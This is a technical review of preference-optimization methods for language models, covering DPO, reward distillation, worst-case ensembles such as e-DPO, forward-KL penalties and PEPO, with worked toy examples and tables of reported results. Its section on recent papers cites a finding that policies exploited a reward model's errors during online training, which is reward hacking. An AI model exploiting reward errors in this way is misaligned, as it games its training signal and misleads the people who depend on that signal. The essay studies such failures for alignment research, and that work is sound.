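In the bag-of-words model, a finite target may help very little. With rewards of 2.0 for "good clear text" and 0.8 for "good clear mess", and β = 0.1, training stops at exactly m = 12, where the loss is zero. By then the policy generates "text text text" 98.5% of the time.

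One could add "text text text" to the data with a score of −1. Plain gradient descent then finds another policy with zero loss. This policy almost always writes strings made up of *good* and *clear*, such as "good good clear", and gives "good clear text" a probability of about 4 in 100 million. A real language model has more ways to fit the scores, but the example shows why adding a few pairs may only move the problem to other strings.

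Distillation does change the role of β. With distillation, β determines where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. In the same model with β = 1, the target margin is 1.2, and training ends with the preferred response close to its highest possible probability. DPO would continue past that point for any β.

### The scale of the scores

A finite target helps only if the reward model's scores are moderate. Fisch and colleagues note that any real-valued reward model implies preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, which rules out DPO's infinite margins. But a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on one label per pair has the same unbounded optimum as DPO, and its scores stay moderate only because developers leave it underfitted. If developers trained it until typical score differences reached 20, the target margins for distillation at β = 0.1 would be 200.

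Score differences in a Bradley–Terry model correspond to win probabilities, so a difference of 1.2 means a 77% chance of winning. Scores from a model trained to predict ratings have no such scale, and an overfitted Bradley–Terry model exaggerates its differences. One can check the scale by finding the multiplier η that minimizes the average of −log σ(ηΔ) over labelled pairs that the reward model hasn't seen, where Δ is the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. If the best η is 0.5, the score differences are twice as large as they should be, and halving the scores before distillation corrects this.

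Doubling all the scores has the same effect on the target margins as halving β, so a β copied from another project is almost meaningless without this check.

### The size of the reward model and the choice of pairs

In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a small policy means a small reward model. Distillation separates the two, and the theorem holds for a reward model of any size. A team training a small policy can therefore use a much larger reward model, which only has to run during scoring. Larger reward models reduced overoptimization in experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which is a reason to use one.

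Fisch and colleagues suggest using the preference data twice, first to train the reward model and then as the pairs for distillation. This requires no new responses, but the reward model was trained on the labels for those pairs. If it has memorized incorrect labels, its scores will reproduce those errors. One way to avoid this is to split the comparisons in half, train a reward model on each half, and use each model to score the half it wasn't trained on.

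Distillation needs no labels, so it can also use new responses sampled from the reference policy and scored by the reward model. Only computing time limits how many can be added. New pairs are also more likely to include the kinds of responses that the policy will produce, which matters because an unscored response has no target.

### Explicit and implicit reward models compared

All of this assumes that an explicit reward model learns more from the comparisons than DPO's implicit reward does. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this with Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward on the same preference dataset, then measured how often each ranked the preferred response first, on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. They repeated this for three training datasets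 and three random seeds.

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, neither the explicit reward model nor the implicit reward had an advantage, and the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments. The implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

Two further tests with Gemma-2B separated the effect of new prompts from that of new responses. The first changed the prompts from Reddit posts to news articles. The second kept the kind of prompts used in training but took the responses from Llama-3-8B models. The explicit reward model did better in both. The second test is more relevant to overoptimization, because a policy's responses also become less like the training data as it drifts.

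However, the explicit reward models were trained for one epoch and the DPO models for two, at different learning rates, so some of the gap may come from these settings. Ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of what a policy writes.

Lin and colleagues therefore also ran DPO iteratively. After a first round on UltraFeedback, the Gemma-2B policy wrote responses to new prompts, one of the two kinds of reward ranked them, and DPO trained on the results. These are the length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval:

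| Source of the rankings | After first DPO round | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

The implicit reward added only a point to the first round's result, while the explicit model added almost four. The 2.7-point difference is not large for a benchmark with 805 prompts, but it agrees with the accuracy results. It supports training an explicit reward model, but doesn't show that a policy should match the sizes of that model's scores, since this procedure used only the rankings.

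### Whether the sizes of the scores help

Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, ran a more direct test. Their method, value-based calibration, uses the same squared loss but divides each score difference by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. They sampled 8 responses per prompt for Anthropic's dialogue data and 16 for Reddit summaries. All the responses came from the fine-tuned starting model, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and were scored by a DeBERTa reward model. The DPO baseline used responses sampled and ranked in the same way, so the only information it lacked was the sizes of the scores.

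| | Calibration better | Tie | DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, human raters | 37.5% | 32.0% | 30.5% |
| Reddit summaries, human raters | 45.5% | 26.0% | 28.5% |
| News summaries, GPT-4 | 54.3% | 7.9% | 37.8% |

Judged by GPT-4, the leads were similar to those from human raters, at 6.5 points on dialogue and 20.9 on Reddit summaries. The models in the last row were trained only on Reddit posts, so the advantage also held on a new kind of text. The human comparison used two raters and 100 prompts, too few to establish a 7-point lead on dialogue, but the lead on summaries is more convincing.

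Mao and colleagues suggest that the lead is larger on summaries because the reward model is more accurate there, at 73.3% against 67.8% on the other task. This is plausible, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps prompts with widely spread scores from dominating the loss, but it also discards the size of the spread. With only two responses per prompt, the standard deviation is always half the difference between their scores, so every target for βm is 2 and the method reduces to a form of IPO. With 8 or 16 responses, the targets preserve the relative spacing of the scores. However, a prompt whose responses are all about equally good still gets targets as widely spread as those of a prompt with clear winners and losers, even though most of its score differences may be errors in the reward model.

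The rest of the loss may matter as much as the targets. Mao and colleagues weight each pair by exp(loss/0.2), relative to the other pairs for the same prompt, instead of averaging over pairs. At the start of training, a pair whose scores are two standard deviations apart has a loss of 4 and gets 3 million times the weight of a pair one standard deviation apart. Training therefore starts with the most clearly separated responses to each prompt. These weights grow with the loss, as KLDPO's do, so one badly wrong score could dominate the loss for its prompt.

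The finite target also may not explain the method's success. At the β of 0.05 that Mao and colleagues used, a score difference of one standard deviation gives a target margin of 20, and if the scores are roughly normal, the optimal policy is about 200 nats from the reference. A single epoch at a low learning rate probably ends well before the policy gets that far. They did not track quality during training, so their results show that calibration reached a better policy, but not that its quality would decline later than with DPO.

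### Squared error or cross-entropy

The squared loss is only one way to match the scores. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, compare it with one that turns both the scores and the margin into probabilities:

KL( σ(ηΔ) ‖ σ(βm) )

Here Δ is the score difference, η scales the scores, and the KL divergence is between two coin flips with these probabilities of heads. (The method's abbreviation, RPO, also stands for an unrelated loss that adds imitation of the preferred response to DPO.) Apart from a constant, the method's loss is the DPO loss with label smoothing, using a separate flip rate for each pair. A score difference of 1.2 implies a 77% preference for the higher-scoring response, so the method trains on that pair as if 23% of raters had preferred the other one. If the difference is infinite, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

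The two losses have the same minimum, βm = ηΔ, but they weight pairs differently. When all the margins are zero, the squared loss has a gradient 6.7 times as large for a pair with a score difference of 8 as for one with a difference of 1.2. For the KL version, this ratio is only 1.9, because σ(8) is already close to 1. The squared loss also keeps increasing βm for the first pair from 5 to 8, which raises the implied preference only from 99.3% to 99.97%.

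Sun and colleagues tested both losses on Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A reward model with 340 billion parameters served as the true judge. It scored several responses to each of 120,000 prompts, and each training pair consisted of the highest-scoring response and a random other one. The table gives each trained model's win rate over its starting point, according to the same judge:

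| Offline loss | 8B, held-out prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval prompts | 70B, held-out prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| KL distillation | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Squared distillation | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |

This result is disappointing for distillation. The scores it used came from the same model used to evaluate the results, so they had no errors, yet KL distillation only roughly matched DPO and squared distillation did clearly worse. Using four responses per prompt instead of two made no consistent difference.

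Two features of the experiment made any benefit from distillation hard to detect. Pairing the best response with a random one leaves few pairs of similar quality, where DPO's lack of information about the size of the reward difference should hurt it most. Sun and colleagues also selected each run's best checkpoint by its score on validation prompts, so the table compares peak performance and doesn't show whether a method declines more slowly than DPO afterwards.

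The two losses also need different tuning. For the squared loss, increasing η is equivalent to decreasing β in proportion, so one of them can be fixed at 1. For the KL version, the ratio of η to β sets the target margin, but their size also matters. With η = 100, even a score difference of 0.2 implies a preference of almost exactly 100%, so the loss behaves like DPO. Sun and colleagues searched η between 1 and 100 and β between 0.001 and 0.01. The best settings could have made the loss behave much like DPO, which would help explain the similar results.

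*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) also uses the extent of a preference, by adding an offset inside the sigmoid of DPO's loss. With an offset of 1.2, the loss becomes −log σ(βm − 1.2). If β = 0.1, this is 0.693 at m = 12, which is DPO's starting loss. It falls to 0.554 at m = 15 and keeps falling as m grows. The offset requires a larger margin for clearer preferences, but it sets a minimum rather than a target, so it doesn't limit drift.

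### Scoring fresh responses during training

Given the theorem's coverage condition, an obvious improvement is to score the policy's current outputs. *REBEL* (2024) applies the regression to relative rewards in this way, turning reinforcement learning into a series of least-squares problems on data collected between rounds. Its theoretical guarantees match the best known for reinforcement learning under comparable assumptions. In experiments on language and image generation, it matched and sometimes beat methods that are much more complex or need much more compute.

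When the policy generates fresh responses at every step, distillation becomes equivalent to reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues show that the squared loss on several fresh responses to a prompt has the same gradient as RLOO, an established reinforcement learning method. RLOO compares each response's reward, minus the KL penalty, with the average for the other responses. Sampling fresh responses also reduces the null-space problem, because any response that becomes likely is soon sampled and scored.

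Fresh responses helped when the true judge supplied the scores. With four responses per prompt, the 70B model's win rate on the AlpacaEval prompts rose from 81.0% to 85.5% for KL distillation and from 73.4% to 76.1% for the squared loss. Several squared-loss runs crashed partway through, while all the KL runs remained stable. KL distillation also raised the reward faster, and its policy drifted more slowly from the reference.

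Generating responses throughout training gives up much of the convenience of direct alignment. It takes less work to train offline, sample new pairs from the trained model, make that model the new reference policy, and repeat. Over three rounds with the KL loss, the 70B model's score rose from 79.3% to 88.1% and then 92.2%. The second and third rounds also used new prompts, so not all of the gain comes from refreshing the responses. The 8B model's score rose similarly over three rounds of DPO, from 68.6% to 84.5%, so repetition helps with or without distillation.

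### Giving the policy a separate reward output

DRDO, a different reward distillation method from Nath and colleagues, adds to the policy a small linear layer that predicts a reward for each response. It trains the differences between these predictions to match the score differences of an explicit reward model. A second loss term trains the policy on the preference labels, with more weight on pairs where it doesn't yet favour the preferred response. DRDO uses no reference policy, which saves memory but removes the usual restraint on policy drift.

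The squared error here is computed on the added layer's predictions, not on βm, so it can change what the policy writes only through the internal layers that the two outputs share. A score difference of 1.2 is therefore not a target for the log-ratio margin, and the argument that distillation makes the optimum finite doesn't apply.

In their main experiment, Nath and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini on Reddit summaries and tested it on 1,000 news articles, with GPT-4o as the judge. DRDO's summaries beat DPO's 81% of the time, and beat those of a distillation method with several reward models almost as often. On AlpacaEval, DRDO won about 62% of comparisons against each method.

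The first figure probably overstates the difference. When GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with human-written ones, the human summaries won 53% of the time against DRDO and 59% against DPO, a gap of only 6 points. One printed summary from the competing distillation method is complete but followed by an apology for being unable to fulfil the request. If many of the baselines' outputs had such flaws, a judge would consistently reject them even when the summaries themselves were about as good.

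The tests on UltraFeedback used DRDO's own reward model as the judge, which favours the method trained to match it. In a check on 40 prompts, the full method beat a version with only the reward term 90% of the time, which is unsurprising because that term alone doesn't directly train the policy's writing. The results give some support for combining scores with labels, but little evidence about matching βm to the scores.

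### When the reward model is wrong

Errors that shift all of a prompt's scores equally don't affect the policy. If all the score differences are too large by the same factor, a larger β compensates. But the policy learns errors in individual differences, and a small β magnifies them. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 in a score difference changes the target margin by 5.

Distillation handles a reward model's low-confidence mistakes better than DPO does. If the reward model ranks two responses the wrong way round by 0.1, the target margin is 1 in the wrong direction, whereas DPO trained on the same ranking would widen that margin without limit. Confident mistakes are more serious because a wrong difference of 3 sets a target of 30, and such pairs also have some of the strongest gradients under the squared loss.

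Systematic errors are the most harmful because, as with biased labels, more data doesn't cancel them. If a reward model adds 0.02 for every token, a response that is 50 tokens longer gains 1 point, and its target margin rises by 10 at β = 0.1. The theorem doesn't protect against this because it only guarantees the best policy for the distilled reward. If that reward is flawed and β is small, the policy may be well past the point where true quality peaks.

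Sun and colleagues tested what happens when the true judge is unavailable for scoring. They trained reward models on the same preference data that DPO used, then scored fresh responses with them during training. These are the win rates on the AlpacaEval prompts:

| | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| Fresh responses, scores from the true judge | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| Fresh responses, scores from a learned reward model | 58.5% | 52.2% |

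With the learned models, training barely improved on the starting point. The learned model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had also measured. But Tang and colleagues had found that online training with a learned preference model beat offline training, so the outcome depends heavily on how good the learned model is. Sun and colleagues describe their reward-model training as naive.

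They did not test offline distillation from a learned reward model, the procedure most teams would use. It should be less vulnerable, because the policy trains on a fixed set of responses and can't keep generating new ones that the reward model overrates. Fisch and colleagues tested it and found that it beat DPO when the training data favoured short summaries and the judge favoured long ones.

An explicit reward model also makes it easier to find out why a policy got worse during training. One can sample responses from the trained policy, score them with the reward model, and have an independent judge compare them with the reference policy's responses. If the reward model rates the new responses highly but the judge doesn't, the reward model is wrong, and distilling more of its scores will make the policy worse. If both rate them poorly, the policy has moved to responses that weren't in the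 training pairs and so were never scored. Adding those responses and their scores to the data is then a sensible next step.

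## Pessimistic distillation over several reward models

A policy that distills a reward model also learns the model's errors. One way to limit the effect of these errors is to train several plausible reward models and look for a policy that does well even under the least favourable one. Fisch and colleagues extended distillation this way and added a penalty on drift, which is useful even with one reward model. The case for using several reward models is weaker, because the theorem behind it is wrong as stated and the best results come from an ensemble designed around a known bias.

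### The worst-case objective

Let S be a set of reward models r₁, …, r_k. The pessimistic objective is

max over π of [ min over i of ( E_π[r_i] − E_ref[r_i] ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

where E_π is the average score of the policy's responses and E_ref that of the reference policy's. The difference between them is the policy's advantage over the reference according to model i. The inner minimum picks the model that shows the smallest improvement, and the best policy makes that improvement as large as possible after paying for drift.

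The objective uses the advantage because reward scores have no natural zero. Suppose reward model A gives the policy's responses an average score of 2 and the reference policy's responses 1, while reward model B gives them 12 and 11.5. Comparing raw scores would make A the worst case only because all its scores are lower. The advantage is 1 under A and 0.5 under B, so B is the worst case.

Subtracting the reference policy's score also means that the reference policy's own objective is zero, since it has no advantage over itself and no KL divergence from itself. The best policy's objective must be at least zero, so under every model in S, its advantage over the reference is at least β times its KL divergence. If one of these models closely matches what raters want, the trained policy should be at least about as good as the reference.

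Fisch and colleagues note that a small S may contain no good reward model, while a very rich S will include some model that penalizes almost any change, so the policy stays close to the reference.

### Theorem 2 and a counterexample

Theorem 2 in their paper turns this objective into an offline problem. Each reward model in S has an optimal policy, which is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). According to the theorem, the policy among these with the smallest forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), maximizes the worst-case objective.

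Two responses are enough to test the claim. Let the reference policy write each of them half the time, and set β = 1. One reward model gives them scores of 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 1:

| Policy | Advantage, first model | Advantage, second model | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Worst-case objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (0.50, 0.50) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal for the first model (0.73, 0.27) | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.11 | −0.34 |
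| Optimal for the second model (0.27, 0.73) | −0.23 | 0.23 | 0.11 | −0.34 |

The uniform policy is best because any move away from it does harm under one of the models. It is not optimal for either model, though, so the theorem rules it out. The theorem is therefore false for this set, since both of the remaining policies are worse than leaving the reference policy unchanged.

The mistake is in the step of the appendix proof that swaps the maximum and the minimum. The proof justifies the swap by the shape of the objective, but the swap also needs a condition on S. It is enough for S to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The proof doesn't assume this, and the paper defines S as a finite list, which can't be convex if it contains two different models. In the example, taking the maximum last gives 0, while taking the minimum last gives 0.12.

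This step is justified more carefully in related work. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, prove that a similar swap is valid under explicit regularity conditions. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) assumes a compact class of reward models and an objective that is "convex-like" in the reward, so that Fan's 1953 minimax theorem applies.

The theorem is easily repaired by replacing S with the set of all weighted averages of its members. This leaves the worst-case objective unchanged, because an average of several advantages is never below the smallest of them. The swap is then valid, and the best policy is the one closest to the reference in forward KL among those optimal for some weighted average. In the example, that average gives both responses a score of 0.5, so the policy stays uniform. The original theorem still holds in some cases, such as when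 the models rank two responses the same way and differ only in the size of the gap.

### The practical loss

Enforcing the theorem's constraint exactly would be difficult, so Fisch and colleagues turn it into a penalty and minimize

L = min over i of L_distill(r_i, π) + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The first term is the distillation loss for whichever reward model the policy already matches best. In the derivation, γ = β/α, where α is the weight on the distillation loss before every term is divided by α. The description of the experiments gives α/β instead, but the derivation is the version to follow. If α is 100 times β, γ should be 0.01, but α/β would give 100. The experiments raised γ from 0.0001 to 0.01 over 10,000 steps, and a constant γ later worked about as well.

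A minimum over losses looks optimistic for a pessimistic method, since the policy can match the easiest model. The pessimism comes entirely from the forward KL term, and that term doesn't repair the theorem. In the two-response example the first term is (1 − |m|)², where m is the log-ratio margin of the first response over the second. At m = 0, a small step in either direction lowers the total loss for any finite γ. Training therefore ends with one response favoured:

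| γ | Final probability of the favoured response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.61 |

Under the practical loss, the policy follows one of the two contradictory models by chance, although the true worst-case policy would follow neither. Every reward model in S should therefore be good enough to serve as the only target, since the policy may end up training on a bad one alone. Adding a bad model under the worst-case objective can only make the policy more conservative.

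The reward models also need a common scale. All margins are zero at the start, so the model with the smallest score differences has the lowest loss. If β = 0.1 and two models score a pair of responses 1.2 and 0.6 points apart, their initial losses are 1.44 and 0.36, so training follows the second model and aims for a margin of 6 instead of 12. That is sensible if the smaller gap reflects real uncertainty, but it is a problem if the second model is undertrained or just uses smaller numbers. Rescaling every model on held-out labels before training avoids this problem.

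The code also differs from the objective in that it takes the minimum separately for each mini-batch, whereas the objective compares the models on all prompts together. The policy can therefore train towards one model on one batch and a different model on the next.

If the loss chose the best weighted average of the models instead of the best single model, it would match the repaired theorem. This would add only one trainable weight per model. Fisch and colleagues did not test this variant.

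### What the forward KL penalty does

Ordinary distillation leaves the probabilities of unscored responses undetermined, and the forward KL penalty settles them. Take the earlier example of three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with β = 1. The reward model has scored the first two at 2.0 and 0.8:

| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ (unscored) | Distillation loss | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
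| A | 0.740 | 0.223 | 0.037 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.900 | 0 | 1.05 |
| C | 0.512 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.11 |

Policy C has the lowest forward KL of any policy with zero distillation loss and leaves y₃ at exactly its reference probability. If each response has its own parameter, this happens for any γ above zero. The distillation loss does not affect the total probability of the scored responses, so the penalty keeps both that total and the probability of each unscored response at their reference values.

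The worst-case objective leads to the same answer. The data place no limit on the score of y₃, so the worst case is a very low score if the policy produces y₃ more often than the reference does, and a very high score if it produces y₃ less often. Only matching the reference probability protects against both cases.

In the four-word model, the penalty lowers the probability of "text text text" from 98.5% under distillation alone to 12.5%. The new optimum keeps *good* and *clear* at their original 25% each and gives *text* nearly all of the remaining 50%. "Good clear text" then has a probability of 3.1%, twice its starting value.

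Even a small γ produces this optimum, but training may take a long time to reach it. After plain gradient descent has fitted the scores, bringing "text text text" back below 50% at γ = 0.01 takes roughly 4 times as long as reaching 95% of the target margin did. At γ = 0.0001, it takes roughly 400 times as long. A run with a very small γ could end with much of the probability still misplaced.

The penalty is convenient because it doesn't require sampling from the policy being trained. Adding it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on responses sampled once, in advance, from the reference policy.

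However, forward KL measures only how much the policy has lowered the probability of the reference policy's responses. In the earlier example, where a response's probability rises from one in a million to one half, the forward KL is only 0.69 nats, compared with 6.2 for the reverse KL used in RLHF. Even if such responses take 99% of the probability, the forward KL is only 4.6 nats, which adds 0.046 to the loss at γ = 0.01. A penalty that small can decide between policies that fit the scores equally well, but it does little to prevent drift when a better fit requires it.

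In the experiments of Fisch and colleagues, the penalty slowed the fall in the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses, even though it did not use those responses. It also reduced the growth of the KL divergence. In early trials, computing the penalty on the reference policy's samples gave slightly better results than computing it on the responses in the preference data.

Liu and colleagues derive nearly the same loss differently. In their objective, an adversary chooses a reward model that fits the comparisons well but gives the policy a low expected reward. Solving it yields the DPO loss plus a supervised loss on baseline responses. If the baseline responses come from the initial model, the supervised loss equals a forward KL penalty up to a constant. If they are the preferred responses in the data, the result is RPO, one of the methods compared in the importance-weighting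 experiments.

Their three-response example compares imitating the preferred response with staying near the reference policy. The reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison prefers the first response to the second. An optimum of DPO can put half the probability on the third response, the worst one. Imitating the preferred response puts all of it on the first. A small forward KL penalty puts about 90% on the first and leaves the third at 10%. Imitation does better here because the preferred response is the best one available, but staying near the reference policy is safer when the preferred response is only the better of two poor answers.

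Liu and colleagues also explain that changing β can't replace the supervised term, because in DPO β changes only the size of each pair's gradient, while the supervised term changes its direction. They prove that a policy trained with their objective, RPO, does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, with a gap inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. They report that RPO beat DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, although Nguyen and colleagues found no advantage with a 3-billion-parameter model.

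### Why one reward model is already pessimistic

When γ is above zero, the policy fits the reward model's scores only approximately, with a distillation loss of some size λ, in return for a lower forward KL. Fisch and colleagues prove that, even with a single reward model, this is equivalent to considering every reward model whose score differences are within a mean squared error of λ from the original's, and choosing the one whose optimal policy is closest to the reference policy.

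This neighbourhood is convex (it contains all the weighted averages of its members), so the flaw in Theorem 2 doesn't affect it. With several reward models, the set is a collection of separate neighbourhoods and usually not convex, so the theory is better supported for one model than for five.

The neighbourhood may be small, however. In the four-word model with β = 0.1, setting γ = 0.01 lowers the final margin from 12 to about 11.6, which corresponds to an error of only 0.04 in a score difference of 1.2. Pessimism this weak has almost no effect on scored pairs, and a reward model that is wrong by a whole point would distort the policy nearly as much as it would without pessimism.

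The same penalty can be added to DPO, a combination called p-DPO, and it gives the loss a finite optimum. If the penalty is computed on the responses in the training pairs and the preferred response's probability is fixed, lowering the rejected response's log-probability by a small amount δ reduces the DPO loss by β · σ(−βm) · δ and raises the penalty by γδ. The two changes cancel when σ(−βm) = γ/β. With β = 0.1, this happens at m of about 22 for γ = 0.01 and about 69 for γ = 0.0001.

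Every pair then has the same target, as in IPO, though the loss rises less steeply beyond it. The target is zero at γ = β/2, so γ has to be well below β/2 for the policy to learn the preferences. A sweep that lowers β to 0.01 while keeping γ at 0.01 would violate this condition.

### The length-bias experiment

To test these methods, Fisch and colleagues used the relabelled Reddit summaries from their study of β, with the same oracle reward model as the judge. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of them. All policies and reward models started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google language model. The comparison included DPO, IPO and four new variants:

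| Method | Trains on | Reward models | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-DPO | Preference labels | None | Yes |
| d-DPO | Score differences | 1 | No |
| dp-DPO | Score differences | 1 | Yes |
| e-DPO | Score differences | 5 | Yes |

For e-DPO, they drew five subsets from each training set, in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the comparisons, and trained a reward model on each. The reward models therefore differed in how much they favoured length, and some were trained on much less data. In a training set of 30,000 pairs where the longer summary wins 20%, it wins only 6,000, so a subset where it wins 80% can contain at most 7,500 pairs.

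Every method improved on the starting policy at every level of bias. When the longer summary won at most half of the comparisons, all three distillation methods beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and e-DPO was generally the best. These settings were harder because the oracle tends to favour long summaries. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the comparisons, d-DPO did best and also significantly outperformed DPO and IPO.

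p-DPO did no better than the distillation methods. This suggests that the explicit reward model mattered more than the penalty, since d-DPO has no penalty at all and still beat DPO. The finite optimum and the restraint on unseen responses, which are the main theoretical arguments for pessimism, don't seem to account for most of the gain.

The results compare the methods' average reward after each was tuned on a validation set. They show that distillation performs better with biased labels, but not whether its quality peaks later or declines more slowly as the policy drifts. The error bars reflect uncertainty from the finite number of test examples, not variation between training runs.

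### An ensemble built around the bias

One objection is that Fisch and colleagues knew which bias the ensemble had to correct. They had introduced a length bias themselves, and they built reward models that differed in exactly that bias. When short summaries usually won in the training data, the ensemble still included a model trained mostly on wins for long summaries, and that model was closer to the oracle. Someone with ordinary preference data may not know which bias to vary.

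Their own analysis supports this objection. They tracked which reward model best matched the policy on each example. When the training data favoured short summaries, the best match was usually a model trained to favour long ones, and vice versa. They suggest that e-DPO succeeds by distilling from models that don't share the data's bias.

The form of the loss may explain this pattern. When the shorter summary is usually preferred, length and quality have opposing effects on the scores of a reward model that favours length, so its score differences are small. A reward model with small differences has the lowest distillation loss at the start of training, and training the policy to match it keeps that loss low.

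The ensemble would pull the policy away from whatever the data favour, whether or not that bias is wrong. This helps when the judge doesn't share the preference and hurts when it does. The results fit this account, since e-DPO was best when the length preference in the training data differed from the oracle's, and a single reward model was best when the two strongly agreed.

Fisch and colleagues also tried an ensemble of checkpoints from the training of a single reward model, which required no knowledge of the bias, but it gave no gain. The checkpoints all learned from the same labels, so they probably shared the same bias, and taking the worst case over them can't reveal it. Early checkpoints also tend to have small score differences, so the minimum may have favoured an undertrained model.

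An ensemble is most useful when a team suspects a specific bias. For example, if raters may have rewarded a confident tone, the team can build subsets of the data in which the more confident response wins at different rates, then train a reward model on each. A d-DPO run is a useful control, because the suspected bias may be a real preference.

### Results without an added bias

On Anthropic's data about helpfulness, which had no added bias, the differences were small. Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the answers:

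| Comparison | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against the starting policy | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| d-DPO against the starting policy | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| e-DPO against the starting policy | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| d-DPO against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |
| e-DPO against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |

In direct comparisons, d-DPO tied exactly with DPO, and e-DPO led it by 2.8 points. A lead of that size would need about 5,000 prompts to reach two standard errors. For ordinary data, these results are a weak reason to train five reward models, or even to switch from DPO.

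### Evidence from other groups

There is little independent evidence on e-DPO. In experiments by Nath and colleagues, DRDO beat e-DPO almost as often as it beat DPO, so the ensemble showed no clear advantage. They also argue that e-DPO's practical use is limited because its set of reward models must be constructed carefully, although they were promoting an alternative that needs only one.

Sun and colleagues did not test pessimism, but the squared loss that e-DPO uses did worse than DPO in their experiments. For offline training they recommend distillation with a KL loss. Putting that loss inside the same minimum and keeping the forward KL penalty might remove some of e-DPO's disadvantage on ordinary data.

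More recent papers do little to settle the matter. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) says the pessimistic version improves robustness, but only in a summary of earlier methods. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) approaches pessimism through conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses held-out examples to decide how large a set of plausible answers must be. Such a rule could eventually replace guesswork about the size of S.

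*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training of reasoning models made reward hacking worse during later online adaptation, when the policy exploited the reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses. This contradicts the usual assumption that keeping a policy closer to its reference during offline training makes it safer later. It doesn't contradict the offline results for e-DPO, but a team that plans a second, online stage should also evaluate the policy after that stage.

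### Costs

Fisch and colleagues trained each policy on 32 TPU v3 chips and each reward model on 16, both at about 0.1 steps per second. A 10,000-step policy run therefore took about 28 hours, or 890 chip-hours. Every 1,000 steps of training took 44 chip-hours for one reward model and 220 for five. If the reward models trained for as many steps as the policy, the ensemble would take 2.5 times as much computing as the policy run.

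Once trained, the extra reward models add little computation, since each one scores every response only once. The forward KL penalty requires the reference policy to generate responses in advance. With one generated response per training pair, the policy processes three responses per pair instead of two. If training several reward models takes too much compute, using one with the penalty keeps the part of the method with the sounder theory. Barla and colleagues avoid reward models altogether by taking the worst case over the implicit rewards of several policies.

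## Combining several policies when there is no reward model

Every DPO policy defines an implicit reward, so several policies trained on different comparisons give several reward estimates without a reward model. PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization), which Barla and colleagues introduced in 2026, takes the worst case over these estimates. It takes no more computation to train than DPO, but it generates text more slowly and doesn't produce a single trained model.

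### How PEPO works

1. Split the comparisons into L separate subsets of equal size.
2. Train one low-rank adapter on each subset, with the base model frozen, by minimizing −log σ(βm + λ).
3. To answer a prompt, give each possible response the lowest probability that any of the L policies (the members of the ensemble) assigns to it.
4. Divide these probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one.

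The shift λ is a small positive number, 0.1 in the main experiments. With this shift, the loss on each pair equals the DPO loss for a βm that is 0.1 higher, so training widens the margin slightly less. If 75% of raters prefer the first response, the best βm falls from 1.10 to 1.05. If all the labels agree, βm still has no finite optimum. Barla and colleagues found that changing λ made no substantial difference, and they rely on the minimum in step 3 for most of the pessimism.

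All members share one reference policy, so the member that gives a response the lowest probability also gives it the lowest implicit reward. Steps 3 and 4 produce the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective for that worst-case reward.

The full method also applies a correction for each prompt. Implicit rewards are defined only up to a constant per prompt, so one member may assign low probabilities to all the compared responses just because it moved probability elsewhere. Before taking the minimum, PEPO divides each member's probabilities by e^ζ, where ζ is the member's average log-ratio on responses to the same prompt in the other subsets. If ζ is −2, this multiplies the member's probabilities by 7.4. A new prompt has no such responses. The version in the main experiments omits the correction.

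Here is an example with three possible responses and the correction set to zero:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Lowest probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| PEPO | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1 |
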